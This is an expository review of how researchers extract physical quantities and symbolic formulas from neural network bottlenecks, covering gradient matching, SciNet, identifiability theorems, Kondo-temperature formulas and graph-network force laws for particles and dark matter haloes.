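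The gradient is sensitive here because it measures how the output responds to changes that hardly occur in the data, such as an increase in a without an increase in b. The gradient is useful for describing the network, but it isn't evidence about nature. If two quantities almost always rise and fall together, the data can't determine which of them matters, and the fact that a network adds them doesn't show which one matters either.

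### Twelve experiments with Siamese networks

Patel and Wetzel applied gradient matching to the single bottleneck neuron of Siamese networks, which never receive the value of the invariant. In the spacetime task, each training example consisted of a random event, the same event as another observer would measure it, and an unrelated random event.

The twelve experiments included the trace and determinant of matrices, the energies of particles in different potentials, and the spacetime interval. Patel and Wetzel report that all their formulas matched the correct expressions. Polynomial regression would probably have worked for the trace, whose encoding was almost linear, so the other quantities are a better test of the method.

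Some formulas looked different from the textbook version but were nearly equivalent. In one energy, the search replaced 2exp(x + 1) with exp(x + 1.684). Since 2 is about exp(0.693), the exact constant would be 1.693, so the two expressions differ by about 1%. The shorter version saves two nodes.

The success rate depends on how Patel and Wetzel chose the formulas. Each search returned a whole Pareto front, and they picked the formula on it that most closely matched the known answer. The result therefore means that every front contained a correct formula, but someone who didn't know the answer might not have chosen it. The correct formula was often at the steepest drop in the loss. A researcher could use this as a rule, but it isn't reliable, because in Wetzel's experiment 5 the correct formula was in a very flat part of the front. Wetzel also suggests discarding formulas with inconsistent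 physical units, such as those that add a length to a time, which a researcher can do without knowing the answer.

Patel and Wetzel suspect a publication bias towards linear encodings. The many nonlinear outputs in these experiments make that plausible, but can't show how many failed attempts other researchers have left out of their papers. Finding out would require retraining published designs from several random seeds and recording how often φ is nearly straight.

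### A gap in the proof

By the chain rule, two functions have parallel gradients if one is an invertible function of the other. Gradient matching relies on the converse, that two functions with parallel gradients express the same underlying quantity. Wetzel offers a proof of this converse for continuously differentiable functions on a region that is compact (bounded, with its edges included) and simply connected (in one piece, with every loop shrinkable to a point).

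A counterexample shows that these conditions are not enough. Take the square on which x₁ and x₂ both run from −1 to 1, and let

g = x₁²,

f = x₁² for x₁ ≥ 0 and f = 2x₁² for x₁ < 0.

The square is compact and simply connected, and f is continuously differentiable because both of its halves have slope 0 where they meet. The normalised gradients of f and g agree everywhere. They are (1, 0) on the right half and (−1, 0) on the left, and both gradients are zero on the line between the halves, which Wetzel's definition allows. But g is 1 at both x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, while f is 1 at the first point and 2 at the second, so f is not a function of g.

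The error is in the step that defines φ′ through ∇f = φ′(g)∇g. This equation assumes that the ratio of the two gradients' lengths depends only on g, which is part of what the proof has to establish. In the counterexample, the ratio is 1 on the right half and 2 on the left, even at points where g has the same value.

The missing condition is that each level set of g, meaning the set of all inputs at which g has a particular value, must be connected. *Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information* (Bigoni, Marzouk and colleagues, 2021) proves the result with this condition, as part of a method for replacing slow computer simulations with faster approximations. The proof joins two inputs that have the same g by a smooth path along which g does not change. The path is perpendicular to ∇g and therefore to ∇f, so f doesn't change along it either, and f has only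 one value for each value of g. If the two gradients also point the same way, f rises whenever g does, which makes φ invertible.

In the counterexample, the level set g = 1 consists of two opposite edges of the square, and no path within the set joins them. Bigoni and colleagues describe the same kind of counterexample to show that their condition is necessary. *Active Manifolds* (2019) has a similar restriction. It recovers a function from its values along a curve that follows the gradient, and these values determine the function only on the connected parts of level sets that the curve touches.

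Some ordinary quantities violate the condition. The points with xy = 0.5 form two separate curves, one with both inputs positive and one with both negative. For spacetime events with s² = −16, t is either at least 4 or at most −4, and no path at constant s² connects the two groups. If the training pairs never reverse time, a Siamese network could separate more unrelated pairs by giving past and future events different outputs at the same s². Its gradients could still be parallel to those of s² everywhere. Gradient matching would then return s², and the researcher would not learn that the network also uses the sign of t.

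Whether a level set is connected also depends on the shape of the data region. The circle x₁² + x₂² = 1.5 is connected in the whole plane, but the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate contains only four separate arcs of it, one in each corner. Even counting the connected parts of a level set is difficult for general polynomials. Bigoni and colleagues don't check the condition in practice, but find that polynomials work well anyway.

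A simple safeguard is to plot the bottleneck output against the formula the search found, as one would to check a known quantity. In the counterexample, the points would lie on two curves instead of one. Patel and Wetzel saw a clear relation in all their plots, though they don't consider such plots a necessary part of the method. They acknowledge that a search could return a formula that matches the quantity only piece by piece, but report that this didn't happen in their experiments.

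The proof also has two smaller errors. Wetzel argues that an invertible φ always has a non-zero slope, but g³ is invertible and has slope 0 at g = 0. A zero slope at an isolated value usually affects few inputs. The definition based on normalised gradients also excludes every decreasing φ, because f = −g has the opposite gradient to g. In practice, the search can put a minus sign in front of the formula.

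### What the method needs from the network and the data

The common activation function ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), causes problems for gradient matching because it has a kink at zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. Wetzel recommends ELU instead, which equals z for positive z and eᶻ − 1 otherwise, and has no kink. Wetzel also advises against using the sigmoid and similar functions in the hidden layers. Researchers who want to match gradients should choose their activation functions accordingly before training.

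Small errors also affect gradients more than outputs. A ripple of 0.01 sin(100x₁) changes the output by at most 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 1. Normalisation makes this worse at inputs where the true gradient is short, because errors can determine the gradient's direction there, yet those inputs count as much as any others. Bigoni and colleagues instead use an unnormalised loss, the average squared length of the component of ∇f perpendicular to ∇g, so short gradients count for little. But this loss depends on φ again, because inputs where φ is steep count for more.

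The inputs should also be able to vary continuously. An Ising spin is always +1 or −1, so s₁ + s₂ and s₁ + s₂³ are equal for every configuration, but their gradients at s₁ = s₂ = 1 are (1, 1) and (1, 3). The data can't determine which of the two a network computes, and gradient matching may return either. Wetzel notes that categorical data and images may not satisfy the conditions of the proof.

A single continuous input is too few, because its normalised gradient can only be +1 or −1 and contains no information about the shape of a function. Very many inputs are also difficult, because the expressions become too large. A plain sum of the 784 spins of a 28 × 28 grid takes 1,567 nodes, far above the limit of 30, so the search would need averages as ready-made building blocks. The classifier experiments have at most six inputs, so they don't test this case.

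Gradient matching also examines one neuron at a time. If a quantity is distributed over several neurons, no single neuron's gradient is parallel to the quantity's gradient, so Wetzel considers the method more useful at bottlenecks. The underlying condition can still be extended to several quantities. If f depends on the inputs only through g₁ and g₂, then ∇f is a weighted sum of ∇g₁ and ∇g₂, whose weights can vary with the input. Bigoni and colleagues use this to construct several polynomial features at once, but they judge the features by how accurately these predict a simulation, not by whether people can interpret them.

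## SciNet and bottlenecks with several neurons

The Siamese networks found one invariant per training run, whereas a bottleneck with several neurons can hold several quantities at once. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a network called SciNet on four simulated physical systems.

### Observations, questions and answers

SciNet has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an observation, such as fifty measured positions of a pendulum, into the values of a few latent neurons, which form the bottleneck. The decoder receives these values together with a question, such as a later time, and predicts the answer, here the pendulum's position at that time. Each training example consists of an observation, a question and the correct answer.

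The question enters only after the bottleneck, so the latent neurons need to hold only the information required to answer the possible questions. An autoencoder's bottleneck, by contrast, must hold enough information to rebuild the whole observation.

The loss has a second term that favours few and independent latent neurons. SciNet takes it from the β-variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives each latent neuron a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single value. During training, the network draws the neuron's value from a normal distribution with this mean and spread. The loss is the squared error of the answer plus β times the sum, over all latent neurons, of

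½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

This penalty is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, in which case the neuron outputs pure noise. More precise neurons, which have a smaller σ, get a larger penalty. If μ varies between inputs with a variance of 1, the average penalty is about 2.3 for σ = 0.1 and 4.6 for σ = 0.01. Neurons that don't improve the answers therefore turn into noise. The average penalty is also at least as large as a standard measure of how strongly the neurons depend on one another, so it can't be small if that dependence is strong.

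### Four simulated experiments

| Experiment | Latent neurons | Error on test data | What the neurons followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | 3 | Below 2% of the amplitude | Damping factor, spring constant, nothing |
| Collision | 1 | Below 4% of the orbit's radius | Total angular momentum |
| One or two qubits | 0–5 or 0–9 | Drops until 2 or 6 neurons | Hard to interpret |
| Sun and Mars | 2 | Below 0.4% of a full circle | Mixtures of two heliocentric angles |

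For the pendulum, Iten and colleagues varied the spring constant κ and the damping factor b but fixed the mass, amplitude and starting phase. One neuron followed b almost linearly, another followed κ almost linearly, and the third stayed nearly constant, so SciNet needed only two numbers. The plots are not enough to tell whether the second neuron encodes κ or the frequency ω, because ω is also close to a straight line in κ over the range used. For a mass of 1 kg, ω² = κ − b²/4, where κ ran from 5 to 10 and b²/4 was at most 0.25. The separation also relied on varying κ and b independently. If stiffer springs had usually come with stronger damping, independent neurons could not have matched κ and b.

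In the second experiment, a free particle hits a particle that rotates on a rod. The encoder received five noisy positions of each particle before the collision. The question contained five positions of the free particle after the collision and a time at which to predict the rotating particle's position. With both masses and the rod's length equal to 1, the rotating particle's final angular velocity is J + v′, where J is the total angular momentum and v′ is one component of the free particle's final velocity. Iten and colleagues gave the bottleneck one neuron, and its output followed J. The network learned how to calculate J, but J was the only quantity the bottleneck needed to hold because the question already supplied v′.

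In the third experiment, Iten and colleagues used SciNet to count the parameters needed to describe a quantum state. A qubit is the simplest quantum system, with two possible outcomes for each measurement. A pure state of n qubits takes 2 × 2ⁿ − 2 real numbers to describe, which is 2 for one qubit and 6 for two. SciNet received the outcome probabilities of 10 or 30 fixed measurements and had to predict the probability for another measurement. The researchers trained three networks at each bottleneck width and kept the best. The error fell as the bottleneck widened, until it had two neurons for one qubit or six neurons for two qubits. When they restricted the fixed measurements so that they no longer determined the state, the error stayed high at every width.

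Deciding how many neurons one qubit needs takes some judgement, because a third neuron reduced the error slightly further. The states of a qubit form the surface of a sphere, and any continuous encoder that maps the whole sphere to two numbers must give some different states the same pair. Three neurons can avoid this by storing each point's coordinates in space.

### Angles seen from the Sun

In the last experiment, the encoder received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, and SciNet had to predict them for each of the following weeks. Iten and colleagues specified in advance that each of the two latent neurons would change by a constant amount every week; the constants were learned in training. The data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime, with Earth and Mars on circular orbits.

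The directions seen from Earth don't follow such a rule, because Mars sometimes reverses its motion across the sky. But seen from the Sun, Earth advances by about 6.9° a week and Mars by about 3.7°. The latent neurons tracked linear combinations of these two angles, although the training data contained no angle measured from the Sun.

SciNet found the conversion between the two viewpoints, but the researchers supplied the preference for uniform motion and the circular orbits that made the heliocentric angles uniform. Mars's real orbit is an ellipse, and its angle seen from the Sun can be about 11° ahead of or behind uniform motion. With real data, the same preference would have favoured a different quantity, the mean anomaly. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that a system may have no representation that follows a rule as simple as uniform motion, and suggest trying more complex rules one after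 another.

The rule also can't separate the two planets' angles, which is why the neurons held mixtures of them. If φ_E advances by 6.9° and φ_M by 3.7° at each step, then φ_E + φ_M advances by 10.6° and φ_E − φ_M by 3.2°, which are also constant.

### Two quantities and a rotation

The same freedom exists in any bottleneck with several neurons. Suppose a task requires two quantities, g₁ and g₂. Two neurons can store them separately, but they can also store

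f₁ = 0.87g₁ + 0.5g₂ and f₂ = −0.5g₁ + 0.87g₂,

which is a rotation by 30°. The next layer can get g₁ back as 0.87f₁ − 0.5f₂, so the prediction error favours neither version. A researcher who fits a formula to f₁ may get a perfect score and still have a mixture that means nothing by itself. With one neuron, the only unknown was the distortion φ. With several, any invertible function of all the neurons together carries the same information.

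Requiring independent neurons helps only in some cases. If g₁ and g₂ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, f₁ and f₂ are also independent at every angle of rotation. If the pair is spread evenly over a square, a 45° rotation turns the square into a diamond. Then f₂ must be near zero whenever f₁ is near its maximum, so the two are not independent. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that independent component analysis (ICA) uses this loss of independence to separate linear mixtures of quantities that are not normally distributed.

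SciNet's penalty is another partial remedy, because SciNet adds noise to each neuron separately. Suppose g₁ and g₂ each have a variance of 1, and the answers stay accurate enough with noise of up to σ = 0.01 in g₁ and σ = 0.1 in g₂. If each quantity has its own neuron, the penalty is 4.6 + 2.3 = 6.9. After a rotation by 45°, noise in either neuron disturbs g₁, so both neurons need σ = 0.01 and the penalty is 9.2. The penalty is therefore lower with separate storage in this example, but if both quantities need the same precision, it is the same at every angle.

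### Why independence is not enough

A nonlinear network can also mix quantities in ways that ICA cannot undo. For example, it can plot two independent standard normal quantities as points in a plane and rotate each point around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. This mixes the quantities in a spiral, but the new coordinates are still independent and normal. The same method works for other distributions if the network first stretches each quantity into a standard normal one and reverses the stretching after the rotation.

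Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999, as summarised in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), that for any two random variables x₁ and x₂, one can construct a function of both that is independent of x₁. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height. Height would therefore count as an independent component of the data, but by the same construction so would weight. The result assumes that the samples are independent draws from one distribution and allows any smooth, invertible mixing.

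In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a related theorem about disentangling, which means giving each underlying factor its own neuron. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible remixings that make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the distribution unchanged. The original and remixed factors then generate the same observations. A method that sees only the observations can't tell the two sets apart, so its output must be entangled with respect to at least one of them. The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, so it doesn't rule out success when a method's built-in biases suit the data, as SciNet's did for the pendulum.

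Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven sets of images, with fifty random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in how well the networks separated the factors, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the seed. No score that could be computed without labels reliably identified the good runs, and researchers looking for unknown quantities have no labels. As the penalty grew, the noisy values drawn during training became less correlated, but for most methods the means, which researchers usually read, became more dependent on one another.

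### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

One remedy is to observe an additional variable that changes the distribution of the hidden quantities. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews results of this kind, which require the quantities to be independent of one another once the additional variable is known. In physics, this variable can simply record which measurements belong together. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) uses the fact that several trajectories come from the same system, and argues that this is a limiting case of an existing theorem. The order of measurements in time can also help, and Hyvärinen's *Publications* lists two methods that use it.

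Another group of results assumes sparsity, roughly that each hidden quantity influences only some of the observed variables. Under this assumption, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) prove that each learned neuron corresponds to one true quantity, up to reordering and an invertible function for each neuron, so fᵢ = φᵢ(gᵢ). The neurons then no longer mix quantities, but each can still distort the one it represents.

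Stronger assumptions also remove the distortion. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) first determines the hidden variables up to an affine map, which is a linear mixture plus constants. Experiments that intervene on the variables then reduce the ambiguity to order, scale and shift. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) leaves only order and positive scale ambiguous, but assumes non-negative neurons and quantities with exponential distributions. A physicist can sometimes intervene on the variables, but can hardly check the distribution of a quantity not yet identified.

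Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks*, separate quantities according to which questions they help answer. A network could store a particle's mass and charge as m + q and m − q, but answering a question about the mass alone would then require both neurons. They therefore use several decoders that answer different questions, and add a penalty to the loss for every neuron each decoder reads.

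In a test with two charged particles, two decoders needed only one mass each, and two others also had to account for the electric force between the particles. The three latent neurons held m₁, m₂ and roughly the product q₁q₂, which determines the force. When two encoders each observed only one particle, neither could compute the product, so they stored the individual charges instead.

The network separates quantities only as far as the decoders' questions require. For two qubits in general (mixed) states, it used 15 of its 20 latent neurons, which is the correct number, and reserved three for each single qubit. Within each group of three, the neurons still held mixtures of the qubit's x, y and z components, because no decoder needed just one of them. Giving different questions to different decoders could also partly separate SciNet's planetary angles. The Sun's direction from Earth is always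 opposite to Earth's direction from the Sun, so a decoder that predicts only the Sun's position needs only φ_E.

Researchers can also accept the mixing and compare whole sets of neurons with the physical variables. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems*, recovered the equations of three known systems from 64 observed variables. The pendulum, with one latent neuron, needed no correction, but the equations for the systems with two and three neurons matched only after an affine map from the latent neurons to the physical variables. Fitting such a map requires the true variables, so the team judged the model by its predictions for systems without known equations. *Discovering Hidden Predictive States in Kinetic Transport* (2026) likewise recommends reporting the angles between learned and physical subspaces, since the correlation with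 any single neuron depends on the choice of coordinates. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026), which tests networks on a classic model of nerve cells, concludes that recovering the hidden states is only part of the evidence for having found the mechanism.

### Choosing the number of neurons

With too few neurons, the network has to combine quantities or leave some out, while with too many it can spread one quantity over several neurons. The simplest way to find the right number is to train a separate network at each width and stop when the error no longer falls, as Iten and colleagues did for qubits. They prove that if the decoder is smooth, the bottleneck needs at least as many neurons as there are independent quantities needed to answer the questions. Without smoothness, one neuron would always be enough, because a single real number can encode any amount of information in its digits.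 The count depends on the data as well as the questions, so a quantity that never varies in the data, like the pendulum's amplitude, doesn't add to it.

One can also start with too many neurons and remove the unused ones. SciNet's penalty did this for the pendulum's third neuron, and *Data-driven Discovery of Lie Symmetries and First Integrals with Latent ODEs* (2026) reports a system whose latent space shrank automatically from eight dimensions to two.

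Ho, Zhao and Wandelt (2023), in *Information-Ordered Bottlenecks for Adaptive Semantic Compression*, train one network for all bottleneck widths instead of a separate one for each width. During training, their layer passes on only the first k neurons and sets the others to zero, and the loss adds up the errors for all values of k. The first neuron is passed on for every k except 0, so the loss falls most when that neuron carries the most useful information. After training, one can set neurons to zero one by one, starting from the last, and measure the error at each width. A statistical test then finds the width at which adding another neuron no longer gives a significant improvement.

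Ho and colleagues tested this on small images of one to four disks. Each disk adds three parameters, two for its position and one for its radius.

| Disks | True number | Principal components | Nearest neighbours | Ordered bottleneck, equal weights | Ordered bottleneck, geometric weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33 | 5.3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 37 | 13.6 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 39 | 16.3 | 10 | 10 |
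| 4 | 12 | 38 | 21.4 | 14 | 12 |

The ordered bottlenecks came much closer than the other methods but tended to overestimate slightly. Ho and colleagues suggest this is because disks can overlap or swap places without changing the image. They also warn that the estimate depends on the network's architecture, and they did not test whether it stabilizes in deeper networks.

Ordering removes only some of the ambiguity. If g₁ is much more useful than g₂, the first neuron has to follow g₁. The second can still hold g₂ plus any function of g₁, because the decoder never receives the second neuron's value without the first's. If both quantities are equally useful, the first neuron may hold a mixture of them.

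### Formulas for the Kondo temperature

Miles, Carbone and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning of Kondo physics using variational autoencoders and symbolic regression*, went on to fit formulas to the latent neurons. They studied the Anderson model, which describes a single impurity in a metal. Three energies characterise the impurity: its electron level ε_d, the repulsion U between two electrons on it, and the strength Γ of its coupling to the metal. Its spectral function describes how readily it accepts or gives up an electron at each energy. At low temperature this function has a central peak, whose width is set by the Kondo temperature,

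T_K = √(UΓ/2) · exp(πε_d(ε_d + U)/(2UΓ)).

Miles and colleagues trained variational autoencoders with ten latent neurons on about 28,000 simulated spectra in which only the parameters U, Γ and ε_d mattered. As they strengthened the penalty, the number of active neurons fell from four to three to two. For a second set of spectra, which also depended on temperature and magnetic field, it fell from six to five to four. These ranges include the true numbers of parameters, three and five, but the penalty alone isn't enough to identify them. For the first set, Miles and colleagues deliberately chose a penalty that left two active neurons, which made the neurons easier to interpret but lost some small side peaks in the spectra.

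The first neuron had a correlation of 0.96 with log T_K. To find a formula without using this knowledge, they ran a symbolic regression on the ratios U/Γ, ε_d/U and ε_d/Γ, which the network had never received. The search maximised the correlation with the neuron, so it ignored scale and additive constants, and it consistently returned

ε_d(ε_d + U)/(UΓ).

This is the exponent of T_K without its constant factor. The logarithm of T_K also contains ½ log(UΓ), which the search could not express because it had no logarithm and received only ratios. Miles and colleagues call the effect of the missing term "small but notable". It seems larger, since the formula's correlation with the neuron was only 0.77. A linear fit would explain 59% of the neuron's variance using the formula and 92% using the full log T_K. Given logarithms and the original parameters, the search tended to find the missing term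 but added several unnecessary ones.

The second neuron followed the asymmetry of the spectrum. Miles and colleagues expected (U + 2ε_d)/Γ, which is zero for a symmetric spectrum, but the search returned ε_d/(U + Γ). The search was working correctly, since this formula correlated better with the neuron. The network had ordered the very asymmetric spectra poorly, and the formula reproduced that ordering. When the team restricted the fit to neuron values between −0.5 and 0.5, the search reliably found the expected formula.

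The researchers knew which formula to expect, but even without that knowledge they could have used symmetry to rule out the wrong one, ε_d/(U + Γ). Reversing the sign of the second neuron's value roughly mirrors the spectrum, so that value should be near zero for all symmetric spectra. A spectrum is symmetric when ε_d = −U/2, but ε_d/(U + Γ) still varies among such spectra. It is −0.25 if U equals Γ and −0.45 if U is nine times Γ.

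The spectra with five parameters were harder to interpret. The latent space split into four clusters, according to whether the temperature, the magnetic field or T_K was the largest energy scale. Miles and colleagues did not report formulas for this latent space. A neuron whose meaning changes between clusters would need a different formula in each.

In *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy*, Chung, Mohan and colleagues (2026) look for the formulas during compression instead of afterwards. Their method, Edwin, penalises latent variables that short formulas cannot relate to known labels, such as positions in space. Several random starts led to the same latent variables and formulas, but the user still has to choose the library of terms.

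## Force laws from the messages of graph networks

Most methods so far have had to work around the distortion φ, for example by keeping to a narrow range of outputs or by matching gradients. A network that adds up many bottleneck outputs before using them leaves much less room for distortion, because the rest of the network must be able to use their sum. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used such a network to recover the forces between simulated particles. They then applied it to simulated dark matter, for which nobody knew an exact formula.

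### Messages, sums and accelerations

A graph network works on objects, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. Here the nodes are particles, each with a position, velocity, mass and charge, and every particle has an edge to every other. The network has two parts, a message function and a node function. The message function takes the properties of two particles, a receiver and a sender, and outputs a list of numbers called the message. For each receiver, the network adds up the messages from all senders, component by component. The node function takes this sum and the receiver's own properties, and outputs the receiver's acceleration.

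This resembles Newtonian mechanics, where the forces on a particle add up to a net force and the acceleration is the net force divided by the mass. Cranmer and colleagues trained the network only on accelerations, not forces, from simulations of four or eight particles in two or three dimensions. The node function gets information about the other particles only through the messages, so a message of two or three numbers is a bottleneck, and the network uses it once for every pair.

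### Why the sum leaves no distortion

Let f be the message, which is the bottleneck output, and let g be the force, which is the underlying quantity. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, ignore the masses for now, and write N for the node function of one receiver. With a single sender, N(f₁) = g₁. With two senders, N(f₁ + f₂) = g₁ + g₂. Therefore

N(f₁ + f₂) = N(f₁) + N(f₂).

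A continuous function with this property is linear, so N(f) = Af for some matrix A. If the message has as many components as the force, A must be invertible, because otherwise the network could not produce accelerations in every direction. It follows that

f = A⁻¹g.

*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had already given a first version of this argument.

Distorted messages can prevent the node function from recovering the net force. Suppose two senders push a receiver along a line with forces 1 and 2, and each message is the cube of the force. The messages add up to 1 + 8 = 9, but forces of 0 and about 2.08 give the same sum. The node function would have to output 3 in the first case and about 2.08 in the second, but it receives the same input in both.

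The matrix A remains unknown, so each component of the message can be any weighted sum of the force's components. Reading a quantity from several neurons usually leaves this kind of ambiguity, but here the mixtures must be linear. The argument also assumes that the network works for any number of particles. If every training example has four particles, each of a receiver's three messages can contain an extra constant c, as long as the node function subtracts 3c. The argument applies to one receiver at a time, so A can depend on the receiver's mass.

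### Narrow messages and penalised messages

Cranmer and colleagues compared four ways of setting the size of the message:

- The standard network had 100 components and no constraint.
- The bottleneck network had two or three components, matching the dimension of space.
- The L1 network had 100 components and a penalty on their absolute values, which pushes unnecessary components to zero.
- The KL network had 100 noisy components and essentially the same penalty as SciNet.

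They then picked the two or three most significant components of each network and fitted each one with a weighted sum of the true force components. The R² scores were:

| Force | Dimensions | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 2 | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges | 3 | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r | 2 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r | 3 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
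| 1/r² | 2 | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r² | 3 | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs | 2 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Springs | 3 | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

The paper's text says that the L1 network had the highest correlations, but in its reported results the bottleneck network's were at least as high in every case except springs in three dimensions. The L1 network failed completely on charges, and it is unclear why. However, it made slightly better predictions in most cases, and it didn't require anyone to choose the message size. For an unknown system, not having to choose the size could matter more than a few hundredths of R².

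The standard network's messages were unreadable, although it predicted almost as well as the bottleneck and L1 networks. For springs in two dimensions, its test error was 0.047, compared with 0.046 for the bottleneck and 0.045 for L1. Good predictions therefore don't show that the messages are readable. With 100 components, the matrix A in the derivation has two rows and 100 columns, so the force is still a weighted sum of the components. But the message can also vary in 98 other directions that the node function ignores, and the components with the largest variance may mostly reflect that variation. The KL network's problem was poor prediction, probably because of the noise in its messages. For the 1/r force in two dimensions, its test error was 3.5, while the other three networks had errors below 0.08.

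Later work has often kept the message narrow. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) typically limits the message to one or two components, mainly to speed up the search for a formula.

### The recovered formulas

Separating the message function from the node function makes symbolic regression much easier. If finding each function requires searching a billion formulas, finding both together requires searching a billion times a billion combinations, while finding them separately requires searching two billion formulas. When Cranmer and colleagues ran the search program Eureqa on the raw data for six particles, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted poorly.

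Applied to the most significant message component, the same program returned formulas such as these, where Δx, Δy and Δz are the differences in position and r is the distance:

- Springs, two dimensions, L1: 0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025
- 1/r², three dimensions, bottleneck: m₂(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)/r³
- A force that acts only beyond r = 2, two dimensions, L1: r(0.19Δx + 0.15Δy) − 0.038 for r > 2, and −0.038 otherwise

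The first formula is almost exactly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which is zero at the springs' rest length of 1, as it should be. The weights 0.60 and 1.36 come from A⁻¹ and have no physical meaning. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) repeated the experiment with new networks and found the weights 1.86 and 0.89, again multiplied, apart from the sign, by almost exactly 1 − 1/r.

The second formula has no Δz, although the simulation was three-dimensional. A referee pointed this out in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). The formula isn't necessarily wrong, because one component of the message can have a small weight for one direction. Cranmer and colleagues chose the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity, and this rule can remove such a direction altogether.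 In their published list for the 1/r² force in two dimensions, this rule selects −142m₂Δy/r³ over (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³, by 0.44 to 0.42, even though the longer formula has about a ninth of the error. Fitting every component of the message, not just the most significant one, would make such omissions easier to notice.

The formula also omits the receiver's mass, m₁, and includes only m₂, although the 1/r² force in these simulations is proportional to m₁m₂. Tan and colleagues explain that the message function can learn accelerations instead of forces, in which case the node function only has to pass on their sum. But for charges, their networks learned messages proportional to q₁q₂ with no mass term. These were forces, so the node function had to divide by m₁. Because the message omitted m₁ in both cases, someone who didn't know the law would also have to read the node function to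 tell whether a message was a force or an acceleration.

Cranmer and colleagues used the program PySR under fixed settings and recovered the correct force law in all eight cases with the bottleneck, in six with L1, in four with KL and in none with the standard network. Tan and colleagues tested four forces in two dimensions and fitted both components of each message, accepting formulas with only Δx or only Δy. The bottleneck again gave the correct form every time, L1 gave it for six of the eight components, and KL and the standard network gave it for four each. In two dimensions, KL succeeded for 1/r and failed for 1/r² in the 2020 study, but the reverse happened in the 2026 study.

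Tan and colleagues also added a fifth design, which starts with a wide message and removes the lowest-variance components during training. It gave the correct form for all eight components. They say it doesn't require knowing the system's dimension, but they also say the removal stops when the message matches that dimension, which seems to require knowing it.

A related network by Cranmer and colleagues adds up energies instead of forces. An energy is a single number, so the message has one component and no directions to mix. After they dropped terms that don't affect the motion, the search result for charges was 0.0019q₁q₂/r, which has the correct form for the potential energy.

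### A formula for dark matter haloes

For the cosmological test, Cranmer and colleagues used a simulation with 215,854 dark matter haloes to predict the overdensity δ at each halo. Overdensity is the local density relative to the average, minus 1. The graph connected haloes up to 50 distance units (about 150 million light years) apart. With an L1 penalty on the 100 message components, only one stayed active. Its standard deviation was about 0.01, while the standard deviations of the other 99 were below 10⁻⁸.

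The search gave, for a halo i with mass Mᵢ,

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇),

where the sum runs over the neighbouring haloes j, rᵢⱼ is the distance and the C's are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.0882. A hand-designed formula, which added up the masses of all haloes within 20 distance units, had an error of 0.121. A version of the new formula that used velocities instead of masses reached 0.120. This could be useful because astronomers can observe velocities more directly.

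The formula does nearly the same as the hand-designed one, which adds up mass within a fixed radius, but its radius is fitted and its edge is soft. The fitted exponent C₇ in the distance term is 20.3, so a neighbour's weight hardly changes up to a certain distance and then drops sharply. At 10% below the distance where the weight reaches half its maximum, it is still 89% of the maximum, and at 10% above it is only 13%. Cranmer and colleagues explain the distance term by the stronger influence of nearby haloes, but the overdensity they wanted to predict was itself a smoothed quantity, so the term may describe the smoothing more than the physics of haloes.

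The two formulas use the halo's own mass differently. With the fitted constants and unchanged neighbours, a larger Mᵢ lowers the predicted overdensity in the new formula but raises it in the hand-designed one. Cranmer and colleagues called the differences between the formulas interesting but less clear, and planned to interpret them in a later astrophysics study.

They also repeated the whole procedure without the densest 20% of haloes, those with δ > 1. The search found the same form again, and none of the seven constants changed by more than about 5%. The average errors were:

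| | Training range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula's error was 28% larger than the network's inside the training range but 37% smaller outside it. This is good evidence that replacing a network with a formula can improve extrapolation, although all the haloes came from one moment in one simulation.

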